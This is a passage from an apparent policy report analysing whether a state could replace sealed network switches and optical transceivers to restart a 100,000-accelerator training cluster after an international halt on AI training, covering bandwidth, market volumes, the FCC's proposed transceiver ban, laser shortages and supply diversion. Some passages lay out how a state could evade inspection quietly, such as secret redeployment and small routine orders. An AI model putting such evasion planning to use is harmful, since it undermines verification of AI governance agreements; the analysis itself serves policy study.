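Ethernet switches are a poor substitute if the sealed parts come from the scale-up network. Nvidia's accelerators have separate NVLink ports that do not work with Ethernet. Without the NVLink switches, all data between GPUs in a rack would have to go through the network cards. The bandwidths below are for one direction and come from Nvidia's specifications.

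| Accelerator | NVLink per GPU | Network port per GPU | NVLink advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.6 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 9 times |
| GB200 | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 18 times |
| GB300 | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 9 times |
| Vera Rubin | 14.4 Tb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | 9 times |

Six Tomahawk 6 chips could carry the roughly 518 Tb/s that the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack can send through NVLink. The bottleneck is instead the bandwidth from the GPUs to the replacement switches, which a state cannot increase without different accelerators or network cards.

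If data exchange over NVLink took 10 percent of a training step, the same exchange at a ninth of the bandwidth would take 90 percent of the original step time, making the whole step 1.8 times as long. At an eighteenth of the bandwidth, the step would be 2.7 times as long. Developers could reduce the slowdown by splitting the model differently, for example with more pipeline parallelism and less tensor parallelism. Even so, a state would prefer to replace its NVLink switches with the same kind, which only Nvidia makes.

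Sealing these switches also has drawbacks for the halt. In an eight-GPU server, Nvidia mounts the NVLink switch chips on the same board as the GPUs, so inspectors could not remove them separately. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the switches sit in trays that technicians can slide out. But large models also use NVLink for inference, so without the switches the owner would lose much of the inference capacity that separation is meant to preserve.

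The distinction between scale-up and ordinary switches may also fade. Dell'Oro Group (2026) expects Ethernet to win in scale-up networks in the long run, though it also predicts strong adoption of UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. Sales of scale-up Ethernet switches were due to start in the second half of 2026. If an accelerator's scale-up ports use Ethernet, a state could replace the switches with merchant products, perhaps after some software work.

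### Switches that are already installed

A state could also take switches out of data centres that the halt does not cover. Arista alone reports more than 150 million installed ports, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Arista Networks Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), but that total covers all speeds and many of the ports must be too slow. IDC no longer publishes port counts, so the number of fast ports can only be roughly estimated from sales. Buyers spent $32.5 billion in 2025, about 44 percent of it ($14 billion) on 200G and 400G switches. At $1,300 per port, the upper limit from DeepSeek's figures, that is around 11 million ports. A three-tier network for 100,000 accelerators needs 500,000 ports, less than 5 percent of one year's worldwide sales.

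Much of this equipment is in front-end networks, which connect servers to storage and to users. Sales for back-end networks, which connect accelerators to each other, overtook front-end sales only in the second quarter of 2026. Front-end networks are moving to the same fast ports as back-end networks. Lightwave's *Dell’Oro Group* article cites a forecast of nearly 100 million ports at 800G and 1.6T in front-end networks by 2028.

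A halt would have to restrict the front-end networks of AI data centres as well as the back-end ones. If inspectors sealed only the back-end switches, the front-end network would still connect the same servers, though it is usually much slower. A server with eight GPUs might have eight 400G ports on the back-end network and one on the front end, which would leave each GPU an eighth of its former bandwidth. That is 50 Gb/s per GPU, or 6.4 Tb/s for a pod of 128, while Scher and Thiergart's cap for such a pod is 1 Mb/s.

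Redeploying switches from elsewhere would slow or stop the services that depended on them, and technicians would have to disconnect, move, install and configure several thousand machines. Older switches also have fewer fast ports. One with a 12.8 Tb/s chip has 32 ports at 400G, and a network for 100,000 accelerators built from these would need four tiers and about 22,000 switches. A government could order its largest cloud companies to give up newer switches, but it would have to put the AI project ahead of the country's other computing. The advantage of redeployment is that it involves no foreign supplier and the state can plan it in secret.

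The second-hand market looks less promising. Brokers resell switches that cloud companies have retired, usually after several years of use, so most are 100G or slower. 800G switches accounted for only 16.4 percent of data-centre switch revenue in 2025, and few of their owners will want to sell during a shortage. A state might find hundreds of suitable switches this way, but probably not thousands of the same model.

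### Russia after 2022

Russia had to find other sources of network equipment after its invasion of Ukraine. Cisco, a major supplier to Russian companies, suspended sales in March 2022 and announced in June that it would leave the country. Juniper, Nokia and Ericsson also suspended sales or withdrew that spring. In 2023 Russian media reported that Cisco had destroyed about $23 million worth of equipment and spare parts in Russia. Western governments restricted exports of switches and later added the customs category that includes them to a joint list of goods they most wanted to stop from being diverted to Russia.

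The Russian government responded within weeks by legalising parallel imports, which are imports of branded goods without the brand owner's permission. By May 2022 it had published a list of the goods covered. Traders then bought Western equipment in third countries and sent it on to Russia. Russian companies also turned to Chinese brands and to domestic makers such as Eltex, which builds switches around foreign chips. But Huawei reportedly suspended new orders from Russian operators in 2022, apparently out of concern about US sanctions.

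Replacements cost more and came without the manufacturers' warranties, repairs and regular software updates. There is no reliable price series for switches alone, but economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese exporters nearly doubled their prices to Russia for export-controlled goods between 2021 and 2024, while raising them only about a tenth for other customers. If a state had to pay double, the 3,900-switch order would cost about $1.2 billion.

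Russia's experience suggests that an embargo makes network equipment expensive and inconvenient but does not cut off supply. The Next Web's *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* similarly notes that resellers, relabelled parts and subsidiaries routinely undermine American restrictions on Chinese hardware.

Russia's experience is weaker evidence about a training cluster. Russian companies mostly needed to keep existing networks running, and they could spread their purchases over years and many small orders. Even one of the country's largest AI supercomputers, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had only 1,592 GPUs, and a two-tier network for that many needs about 75 switches with 64 ports each. A state replacing the network of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would need thousands of the newest switches at about the same time. Brokers in third countries would have trouble filling that order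 quietly, especially if the United States and China were both trying to enforce the halt.

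## Buying replacement transceivers

A state equipping a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have to buy several hundred thousand transceivers but only a few thousand switches. Manufacturers build transceivers to common specifications and produce tens of millions a year, so the order would be easier to fill than its size suggests. But Chinese companies make most of them, and since August 2026 the US government has been considering a ban on new Chinese models.

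### Inside the module

An 800G transceiver is a metal module about ten centimetres long, with an electrical connector at one end and a socket for fibre at the other. The switch typically sends it data over eight parallel electrical lanes of 100 Gb/s each. Crossing the circuit board from the switch chip to the front panel distorts these signals, so a digital signal processor (DSP) inside the module cleans them up. Quinn, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote in 2026 that the DSP uses roughly half the module's power.

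A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator varies its brightness to represent the data. Modules at these speeds use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. Some makers combine the laser and modulator on one chip, called an electro-absorption modulated laser, and use one for each lane. Others use silicon photonics, in which the modulators are built on a silicon chip and several lanes share one continuous laser. Both methods need lasers made of indium phosphide, because silicon tends to release energy as heat rather than light. Lenses guide the light into the fibre, and isolators shield the laser from reflections. Quinn cites Innolight's estimate that such passive parts account for 10 to 20 percent of a module's material cost.

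In the other direction, a photodetector converts incoming light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and the DSP recovers the bits. A small microcontroller controls the laser and the DSP and reports to the switch. The metal housing carries heat away.

### Why one maker's module can replace another's

A switch depends on what a module does at its two ends, whatever is inside it. Companies have therefore published multi-source agreements, which are specifications that any maker can follow. The two main ones for fast modules, QSFP-DD and OSFP, set the size, pins and power limits. The IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the Ethernet standard, and the Optical Internetworking Forum specify the electrical signals between switch and module. IEEE standards and other industry agreements specify the wavelengths and power of the light and the number of fibres.

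A buyer can therefore put one company's module at one end of a fibre and a competitor's at the other, even if one has a separate laser for each lane and the other uses silicon photonics. A state could split its order among half a dozen makers and use whichever modules arrived first.

The state would still have to buy variants that match the owner's equipment and cables. A QSFP-DD module does not fit an OSFP socket. Nvidia's switches take OSFP modules with cooling fins on top, while its network cards take a flat-topped version. The optical type must match too. DR4, a common 400G type, uses four fibres in each direction and reaches 500 metres, while FR4 sends four wavelengths down a single fibre in each direction and reaches two kilometres. A DR4 module can't communicate with an FR4 module, and the owner will have laid cables for one or the other. This should not delay a prepared buyer for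 long, because the owner's records list the part number of every module that went into the store.

### Coding, firmware and qualification

Every module has a memory that stores its maker's name, part number and serial number, and the switch reads it when a technician plugs the module in. Some brands' switches reject modules with unfamiliar codes, or warn the operator about them, to favour the brand's own modules, which cost more. This obstacle is mostly commercial. Cisco lets customers override the check, although it may decline to support them if the module causes a fault, and resellers sell modules already coded for each brand. White-box switches with open software such as SONiC usually have no such check.

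Firmware, the software that runs on the module's microcontroller, causes more trouble. Makers interpret the common management specification slightly differently, and a DSP setting that works in one switch may give a poor signal in another. The link may then never come up, or may drop out every few hours. Such faults would be a nuisance in an office, but they can stall a training job that depends on every link. If 1 percent of 600,000 transceiver ends were affected, technicians would have to find and fix 6,000 faults.

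Large buyers guard against this by qualifying each model before they deploy it. Digital Citizen's *FCC Considers Ban on Chinese Optical Transceivers*, an article on a small technology site, says engineers must test a new module with the switches, signal processors, cables and firmware it will work with. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports that the market research firm TrendForce lists customer qualification among the things that would be hard to scale up quickly if buyers had to leave Chinese suppliers. Cignal AI agrees that the largest cloud companies cannot change suppliers easily, but considers the lack of factories outside China a bigger problem.

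A state replacing sealed modules has an easier task than a cloud company changing suppliers. If it can buy the same models it owned before, it has already qualified them. If it can't, it could test alternatives on a small cluster during the halt, since buying a few hundred modules would attract no attention. It also needs the links to last only for one training run of a few months, not for the years of service a cloud company wants.

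Switches with built-in optics, such as one version of Nvidia's 144-port model, are the exception because they have no module that the owner can swap for another company's.

### The size of the market

TrendForce forecast shipments of about 63 million transceivers of 800G and above in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. The all-optical, three-tier network for 100,000 accelerators has 600,000 transceiver ends at 400G, equal in capacity to 300,000 modules at 800G. That is about 0.5 percent of the 2026 forecast, or less than two days of world output.

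| Network for 100,000 accelerators | Equivalent 800G modules | Share of 2026 forecast | Days of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400G, copper in the racks, thin top tier | 115,000 | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| 400G, three tiers, all optical | 300,000 | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| 800G, three tiers, all optical | 600,000 | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| 1.6T, three tiers, all optical | 1,200,000 | 1.9% | 7 |

The forecast of 63 million modules may be too high. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) also values the market at $26 billion, up from $16.5 billion in 2025. That works out to about $410 per module, which looks too low for modules of 800G and above, since Cignal AI's quarterly figures imply an average of about $500 even with cheaper 400G modules included. The two forecasts may cover different sets of products. If the dollar figure is right and the average price is nearer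 $800, the industry will ship about 32 million modules and the cluster's share rises to 0.9 percent.

Cignal AI puts worldwide revenue from data-centre optical components at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Buying 600,000 modules at 400G would cost $300 million, or 4 percent of that quarter's revenue. That is a smaller share than the corresponding switch order, which came to as much as 9 percent of a quarter's spending on fast switches. TrendForce's count of 63 million excludes 400G modules, so a state rebuilding at that speed could draw on additional supply.

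Makers have already promised much of this output to customers. TrendForce notes that Nvidia and other large system vendors are signing long-term agreements and relying less on the spot market because lasers are scarce. A new buyer would have to wait, but the governments most likely to break a halt have domestic companies that already hold such agreements. Cignal AI estimates that the largest American cloud companies account for over 60 percent of Innolight's business, or about $1.6 billion a quarter on its figures. A $300 million order would equal about two and a half weeks of what those companies receive from Innolight alone. If the deliveries continued, the US government could redirect modules to its own project without placing new orders abroad.

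### Who makes them

Innolight, a Chinese company, is the largest transceiver maker. According to Cignal AI, it had $2.6 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 34 percent of the market, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Eoptolink, also Chinese, was second with $1.1 billion, or 14 percent. These two and HG Genuine, a third Chinese maker, together held 51 percent, so HG Genuine had about 3 percent. Source Photonics, which manufactures in China, had a single-digit share.

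Coherent is the leading American maker, and some of its factories are in China. Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second, so Coherent must have had less than 14 percent of the market. Lumentum, another American company, left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Applied Optoelectronics had revenue of $81 million, about 1 percent of the market. Many non-Chinese brands, including Nvidia, rely on contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, which builds most of its modules in Thailand.

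Published figures for the Chinese share range from 56 percent to about two thirds. According to I-Connect007, TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies will have 56 percent of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, with Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group accounting for 46 percent. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a buyers' guide from the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, attributes two more figures to the research firm Counterpoint, one for revenue and one for units.

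| Estimate | What the firm counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in I-Connect007 | Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | 56% |
| Cignal AI | Revenue from data-centre optical components, first quarter of 2026 | About 60% |
| Counterpoint, in Fusion Worldwide | Revenue from data-centre transceivers | About 60% |
| Counterpoint, in Fusion Worldwide | Units | About two thirds |

These figures are compatible. If Chinese companies sell two thirds of the units but earn 60 percent of the revenue, their average module costs about three quarters as much as other companies'. They may charge less for the same product or sell more of the cheaper kinds. The 56 percent is a share of production capacity, so it can be lower than the share of units if Chinese factories run closer to full capacity than others do.

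Cignal AI classifies companies by headquarters, which does not always match where they make their products. Innolight and other Chinese makers have been adding factories in Thailand and Indonesia, while Coherent makes some of its products in China. Headquarters would matter most if Beijing ordered its companies to stop selling to a state that had broken the halt. A blockade or a ban on exports from Chinese territory would leave the factories in Southeast Asia running, at least until they ran out of Chinese components.

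The non-Chinese part of the market is large compared with what one cluster needs. A third of 63 million modules a year is 21 million, so the companies outside China would make 300,000 in about five days.

### The American dispute over Chinese modules

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has authority over transceivers because fast digital electronics emit radio waves as a side effect. Most electronic devices need the agency's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and a 2021 law forbids the agency to authorise anything on that list.

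For years the list mainly named companies, such as Huawei. In December 2025 the agency began adding whole categories of foreign-made equipment, first drones, then routers. It added power inverters and robots in July 2026.

That month, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) also barred new authorisations for devices containing "logic-bearing" parts from companies on the list. The definition covers nearly any digital component with a clock faster than 9,000 cycles per second, and Quinn notes that it includes transceivers. Two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, had named transceivers in comments to the agency and argued that the risks were especially high in data centres. But the largest Chinese transceiver makers are not on the list, so the order did not affect them. The FCC declined to extend the order to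 every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction because the record contained too little evidence to support that.

On 4 August Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a broader measure that would bar imports of new models of Chinese transceivers, according to a summary in China Economic Review, *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting American data centres. They hoped to publish the rule and have it take effect before the end of the year, but the agency could still change or shelve it.

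Investors reacted as though American makers would simply take over the business. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* that Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 percent in a day. Quinn reports that Innolight had fallen 10 percent by the end of the week and that Coherent rose 17 percent.

Nobody outside the government knew what "new" or "Chinese" would mean. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's guide to the list, explains that companies may keep importing devices the FCC has already authorised, but need a new authorisation for any new model or variant. Cignal AI expects even minor revisions and cheaper versions of today's 800G and 1.6T modules to count as new. It also asks whether a module is Chinese if Innolight sells it under its TeraHop brand, assembles it in Malaysia and uses an American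 DSP and American lasers.

A rule modeled on the FCC's entries for drones and routers would be much broader. Quinn points out that those entries cover anything made outside the United States or without mostly American content, unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exemption. Such a rule would also cover the modules Fabrinet makes in Thailand, which are among the main alternatives to Chinese ones.

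### The case against the ban

Opponents emphasised the cost to American companies. In a 5 August note quoted by Stanciuc, Counterpoint's Neil Shah warned that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would pay more and get less work from their accelerators. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, asked the FCC on 13 August to keep transceivers off the list. Quinn found that by 21 September no individual cloud company, switch maker or optics company had filed its own comments.

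Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, which draws on a Reuters report from November, says that Microsoft met the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. ITI's general counsel, John Miller, warned that a ban could almost halt data centre construction and that, without transceivers, the AI chips "literally could just sit there". BolNews' *Microsoft Opposes US Ban on Chinese AI Data Center Parts* adds his point that many cloud companies have already bought the chips.

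Miller's clients have billions of dollars at stake, and his warning fits a complete cut-off better than the rule Reuters described. Under that rule, cloud companies could keep buying models the FCC had already authorised, so the pressure would build more slowly, as makers replaced those models with revised ones. Miller is right that clusters need transceivers, and separation depends on the same fact. But his members could still use some of the idle chips to serve finished AI models, since copper cables can connect the machines in a rack.

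Analysts with less at stake reached similar conclusions about supply. Cignal AI says that Fabrinet would need years to replace the three main Chinese makers, and that assembly, testing and qualified factory space are harder to expand than laser production. According to Tom's Hardware, only two US-based companies, Coherent and Lumentum, make the modules that data centres need. That count omits Applied Optoelectronics, which Cignal AI mentions, but the company's 1 percent of the market does not change the conclusion.

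Cignal AI explains that Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent, the American optics companies that seemed to have the most to gain from a ban, do not want to make more modules because they already sell the most profitable components. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil might benefit, but only after heavy investment that they could lose if policy changed. A ban would also invite retaliation. Cignal AI thinks that China could restrict exports of rare earths and shut down the indium phosphide processes that laser makers rely on.

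Cignal AI earns its revenue from the optics industry, which a ban would disrupt, and says it does not expect the ban to last. Its estimates of factory capacity are still credible because TrendForce and Counterpoint reach similar conclusions from their own data.

### The security argument

Supporters of a ban say the buildout is making the United States dependent on equipment it can't trust. In Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies says transceivers "definitely pose a risk". The FCC argued in its July order that a hidden flaw in a chip could lie dormant for years and antivirus software and firewalls would probably miss it.

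Quinn examines the three dangers officials named, data theft, malware and disruption, and finds only disruption plausible. Cloud companies generally encrypt data before it reaches the module, and the module has no outside connection for sending it anywhere. Malware would need an existing bug in the switch software that reads the module's memory, and nobody has documented such an attack through a transceiver. Disruption through sabotage is possible in principle, since researchers have built chips with hidden triggers that ordinary testing would miss, but there is no confirmed case in commercial computing hardware.

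Disruption is also the main danger for a state breaking a halt. A rival that wanted to enforce the agreement would have a reason to sell it modules that fail under heavy use. A careful buyer would test samples and buy from several suppliers, which would take extra time.

### Where the rule stands

By November the administration was considering a compromise that would ban only Chinese modules that run at 3.2 Tb/s, twice the speed of the fastest in general use. Tom's Hardware reports that makers are not expected to expand production of these modules until 2028, with installation from 2029, which would give American suppliers time to build factories. The ban would still hurt Innolight, which Cignal AI expects to be one of the leading makers of 3.2 Tb/s modules.

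The FCC had apparently not issued any transceiver rule by late November 2026. *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List*, an update from the law firm Steptoe dated 25 November 2026, names drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots as the categories the agency had added to the list, but not transceivers.

Either version of the ban would do little to stop the US government from replacing sealed transceivers. The compromise would not touch the 400G, 800G and 1.6T modules that today's clusters use, and the August draft would exempt models already on sale. The government could also waive the rule. Steptoe reports that the FCC now approves exemptions for other categories in 24 days on average and has granted them to 71 companies. Even if American cloud companies needed a decade to stop using Chinese modules altogether, they would have to replace a supply of tens of millions of modules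 a year, whereas a government rebuilding one large cluster needs a few hundred thousand.

A Chinese refusal to sell would be more serious for the United States, though it could still buy from makers outside China. China has the advantage of doing most transceiver assembly at home, but it depends on foreign suppliers for high-end lasers.

If a halt restricted the trade in transceivers, the restriction would be difficult to police. Cignal AI says that companies could easily get around any rule based on country of origin, and gives the example of Cisco putting its own label on a module made by Innolight. Modules are also small. Each weighs roughly 100 to 200 grams, so 300,000 would weigh 30 to 60 tonnes before packaging, and a large cargo plane can carry about 100 tonnes.

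## Delivery times in the 2026 shortage and after a halt on training

In a few days, the world's factories make enough transceivers to equip a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, but other customers have already claimed most of that output. The delivery time, which is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods, is usually much shorter than the time a maker needs to add factory capacity. In an October 2026 interview reported by Asianet Newsable, Michael Hurlston, chief executive of the American laser maker Lumentum, said that new capacity takes three to five years to build. A state that needs a few hundred thousand transceivers can avoid that wait by getting ahead of another buyer, because existing factories ship more than that every week.

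### How long buyers wait

Large buyers negotiate delivery dates privately, so public figures are scattered and come mostly from sellers. The shortest is from Vitex, an American supplier, which offered 800G and 1.6T modules within four to seven weeks in its press release *800G OSFP DR8 transceivers and full cable portfolio shipping in 4-7 weeks* (2026). The release gives no quantities, and a supplier that can deliver a few thousand modules in that time may not be able to deliver 300,000.

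Factories that serve the largest customers have longer queues. At an optics fair in Shenzhen in September, exhibitors of 1.6T modules told reporters that their orders ran into the next year, according to 东方财富网's *订单排到明年！1.6T站上了光模块“C位* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *深圳光博會驚艷…1.6T躍主角 產業鏈新一輪產品迭代來了* reports that 800G still made up most deliveries and that most exhibitors described 1.6T supply as somewhat short of demand. A 400G module of the common DR4 type has four 100G lanes, half as many as an 800G module, and uses the same lasers, so buyers probably wait about as long for it as for an 800G module.

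Switch makers publish sales figures but rarely delivery times. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* reports that Arista's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 38 percent higher than a year earlier and that Cisco's networking revenue rose 28 percent. Both companies were evidently shipping large volumes, but a new customer might still wait, and Dell'Oro's forecast that supply would limit sales for another year or two suggests the wait would be months.

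Large buyers of fibre cable wait 20 weeks and small ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* reported in December 2025 that delivery times for lasers already stretched beyond 2027.

| Part | Time from order to delivery | Date | Buyer and source |
|---|---|---|---|
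| 400G transceivers | Probably similar to 800G | 2026 | Estimate from shared lasers |
| 800G and 1.6T transceivers, from a supplier | 4 to 7 weeks | March 2026 | Size not stated; Vitex |
| 1.6T transceivers, from the factory | Into the next year | September 2026 | Existing customers; 东方财富网 |
| Data-centre switches | Probably several months | 2026 | New customers; estimate from Dell'Oro's forecast |
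| Lasers with built-in modulators | More than two years | December 2025 | Buyers without reserved capacity; TrendForce |
| Lumentum's lasers | After early 2029 | October 2026 | New customers; Asianet Newsable |
| Fibre cable | 20 weeks | Mid-2026 | Large buyers; Tom's Hardware |
| Fibre cable | Up to a year | Mid-2026 | Small buyers; Tom's Hardware |

The longest waits in the table matter least to a state rebuilding its own cluster. It would buy finished modules, which already contain lasers, and the fibre would still be in the building because separation removes only the equipment at its ends. A state that changed to a layout with several planes would have to lay new cables, but these would not use much fibre. Two hundred thousand cables with eight fibres each and an average length of 50 metres contain 80,000 kilometres of fibre, which would cost about $500,000 at the $6.30 per kilometre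 that Tom's Hardware gives. Making the fibre into finished cables with connectors costs far more, but a state could order the cables early without attracting much notice.

### Why lasers are short

Lasers limit how many modules the industry can make. Few companies make the kind with a built-in modulator, which suits the longer links in a data centre. TrendForce names Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Broadcom. Nvidia reserved a large part of their capacity in advance, partly because its own switches with built-in optics were behind schedule and it still needed separate modules. Other buyers then turned to silicon photonics, but the simpler lasers it uses soon became scarce too, because production equipment arrives slowly and each laser has to be cut from its wafer and run for a long time to find the weak ones.

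*Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* (Vallo), by an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, argues that "indium phosphide shortage" is a misleading phrase, because raw wafers are available and the industry instead lacks production lines that make lasers reliable enough for large cloud companies. This favours a state in a hurry, because cloud companies want modules that last for years, while a state that needs them for one training run could accept less-tested lasers and replace the ones that fail.

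Lumentum's output has grown quickly, but demand has grown faster. According to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026), demand exceeded the company's capacity by about 30 percent in 2025, and it rationed supply to its most important customers. *光通訊成AI新瓶頸！Lumentum：這一「半導體材料」短缺恐比記憶體更嚴重* (莊) quotes Hurlston telling investors that the shortfall had widened from 25–30 percent to more than 30 percent in one quarter, even though revenue had grown 90 percent in a year.

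By October he was describing an even longer queue, with Lumentum's output sold out until early 2029 and some products expected to remain 30 percent short through 2028. 聯合新聞網's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初*, a fuller account of the same interview, adds that for certain other products the company would still be unable to meet about 70 percent of demand at the end of 2027. That figure comes from this article alone, as Asianet Newsable gives no percentage for those products. The 聯合新聞網 article also reports that Lumentum had expanded its main plant near Tokyo twelvefold in two years.

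Nvidia protected itself further in March 2026 by investing $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. *The Laser Ceiling*, from the investor newsletter nexusfinance, describes purchase commitments worth billions more and rights to future capacity, and compares the arrangement to an option to jump the queue. The deals are not exclusive, so both companies can still sell to Nvidia's competitors. But Nvidia's reservations leave fewer lasers for everyone else, and Hurlston doubts that the two companies together could satisfy Nvidia and their other customers.

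Chinese module makers have also had trouble getting parts. The Business Times' *China’s AI suppliers can’t keep up as component shortages bite* reports that Innolight's prepayments to suppliers rose more than tenfold in the first quarter of 2026, to 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million), as it booked materials early. Suzhou TFC, which makes optical components, told investors in April that missing materials had affected some of its products, but Eoptolink expected stable supplies in the second half of the year.

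### The forecast that the gap would close

The market research firm LightCounting also expected the shortage to ease. In its 2025 report on Ethernet optics, it predicted that laser shortages would limit growth until the end of 2026, according to Lightwave's *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030*. Early in 2026 it changed the date to the middle of the year, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. In April it found that demand for transceivers exceeded supply by about 30 percent and moved the date back to the end of the year.

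The April forecast has not held up so far. LightCounting's own August report still put demand about 30 percent above supply, according to IEEE ComSoc, and cloud companies were adding suppliers, going from two or three each to between five and seven. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reports that Lumentum still described its capacity as "effectively sold out" in early November. The forecast ran to the end of December, but nothing in the autumn's news suggested it would come true.

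As 莊 points out, the value of Hurlston's company depends partly on how long the shortage lasts, so he has a reason to emphasise scarcity. LightCounting's August figure is better evidence, because the firm sells research to both buyers and sellers and has less to gain. LightCounting was partly right about supply, but demand grew just as fast. Coherent expected to double its internal indium phosphide capacity by the end of June, a quarter ahead of schedule, by moving from three-inch to six-inch wafers, and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027.

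If demand is 30 percent above supply, makers can still fill about 77 percent of orders. Some of the unfilled orders may be duplicates, because buyers who fear a shortage often order the same part from several suppliers and keep whichever delivery comes first. Duplicate orders are easier to place when buyers have more suppliers, and they could make the reported gap larger than the true one.

### The switch shortage of 2021 and 2022

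Buyers of network switches went through a similar shortage after the pandemic. Cheap, ordinary chips, such as power regulators, ran short across the electronics industry, and manufacturers could not ship a switch that was missing even one. Customers waited many months, and more than a year for some models. By spring 2022, Cisco had a backlog of over $15 billion, more than a quarter's revenue.

The 2021 chip shortage also affected laser makers. In August 2021, Lumentum expected a lack of semiconductors to reduce its next quarter's revenue by more than $30 million, or about 6 percent, according to TheStreet's *Lumentum Stock Jumps As Apple Supplier Beats On Earnings, Notes Chip Shortage*. In 2026, Lumentum's own products are in short supply.

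Factories kept shipping even at the worst point of the 2022 shortage, and Cisco's revenue for the year to July 2022 rose about 3 percent, to $51.6 billion. New customers waited a long time because many orders were ahead of theirs, and a customer with enough influence could have moved up the queue. Delivery times in 2022 are therefore a reasonable guide to how long an ordinary company would wait for several thousand switches in a shortage, but a poor guide for a government.

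### Why a queue does not stop a government

TrendForce forecasts 63 million modules of 800G and above in 2026, or about 1.2 million a week. A 100,000-accelerator cluster needs 300,000 modules at 400G, which is a quarter of one week's output. No buyer could take a full week's production, so the delay depends on the share a state can divert.

| Share of world output | Thin network, 115,000 modules | Full 400G network, 300,000 modules | Full 800G network, 600,000 modules |
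|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 weeks | 25 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 5% | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20% | Half a week | 1.2 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

If the industry ships only about 32 million modules, as TrendForce's revenue forecast implies at $800 each, every figure in the table doubles. Other counts suggest the number is closer to 63 million. Vallo reports that Yole Group counted more than 55 million modules of 400G and above in 2025 and expects about 150 million of 800G and above over 2026 and 2027 together. Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* gives a lower 2025 count of more than 42 million modules of 400G and above. The two firms evidently define the market differently, but both totals are well above 32 million.

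A state has three ways to get a larger share, and the first is to pay more. Paying double for 600,000 modules of 400G would add about $300 million, or 7 percent of what the accelerators cost. Extra money works best with suppliers that hold stock or have not yet committed their output. It works less well with a maker that has signed long-term contracts, because the maker could lose a customer like Nvidia by breaking them.

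A government can also use the law to obtain supplies. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before commercial ones. During the pandemic, the government used it to give Covid vaccines priority at drug factories. Horizon Therapeutics ran out of its treatment for thyroid eye disease for several months from December 2020 because its contract manufacturer had to give the production slots to vaccines. China's 2010 national defence mobilisation law allows the government to requisition civilian goods when it judges the country's security to be under threat.

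These powers apply only within the United States, but the supply chain spans several countries. Lumentum is American, but its main laser plant is near Tokyo and another is in Britain, so the US government would need the cooperation of Japan or Britain, both of which might support the halt. RTTNews' *Lumentum Q1 Earnings Surges, Shares Fall On Acquisition News* (2026) reports that the American chip maker Marvell agreed in November 2026 to buy Lumentum for $115 billion. The sale would bring lasers, signal processors and switch chips under one American owner, but it would not move the plants.

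China's module makers could keep assembling modules for a while from their stock of lasers if other governments blocked laser sales to them. If they had only a month's supply and 60 percent of the world's module production, they could assemble about 3 million more modules, enough for ten clusters.

The quickest way is to take over another buyer's deliveries. The investor newsletter nexusfinance cites reports that Meta buys 10 to 12 million transceivers a year and Amazon about 5.5 million. These figures are second-hand but plausible against a world total of 63 million. At 11 million a year, Meta receives about 210,000 modules a week, so ten days of its deliveries, or about three weeks of Amazon's, would equip the cluster.

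Some of the diverted modules would be the wrong type. Meta may buy modules for two-kilometre links when the state's cables need 500-metre ones, or modules with the wrong casing. An AI company's own warehouse is the best place to find matching parts, because the company will have bought spares for the clusters whose networks are under seal.

Switches are harder to get this way. Those for a 100,000-accelerator cluster would cost up to 9 percent of a quarter's worldwide spending on fast switches, or a little over a week of purchases. A state that could divert a tenth of that market would need up to about twelve weeks to get them. If it started only after breaking the agreement, the switches would probably arrive last.

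A large diversion would be hard to hide. Suppliers would know that their shipments had been diverted, foreign customers would complain, and inspectors could compare customs records from several countries. A state that wanted secrecy would settle for 1 percent of world output, wait about six months, and have a domestic cloud company place the orders in the ordinary way.

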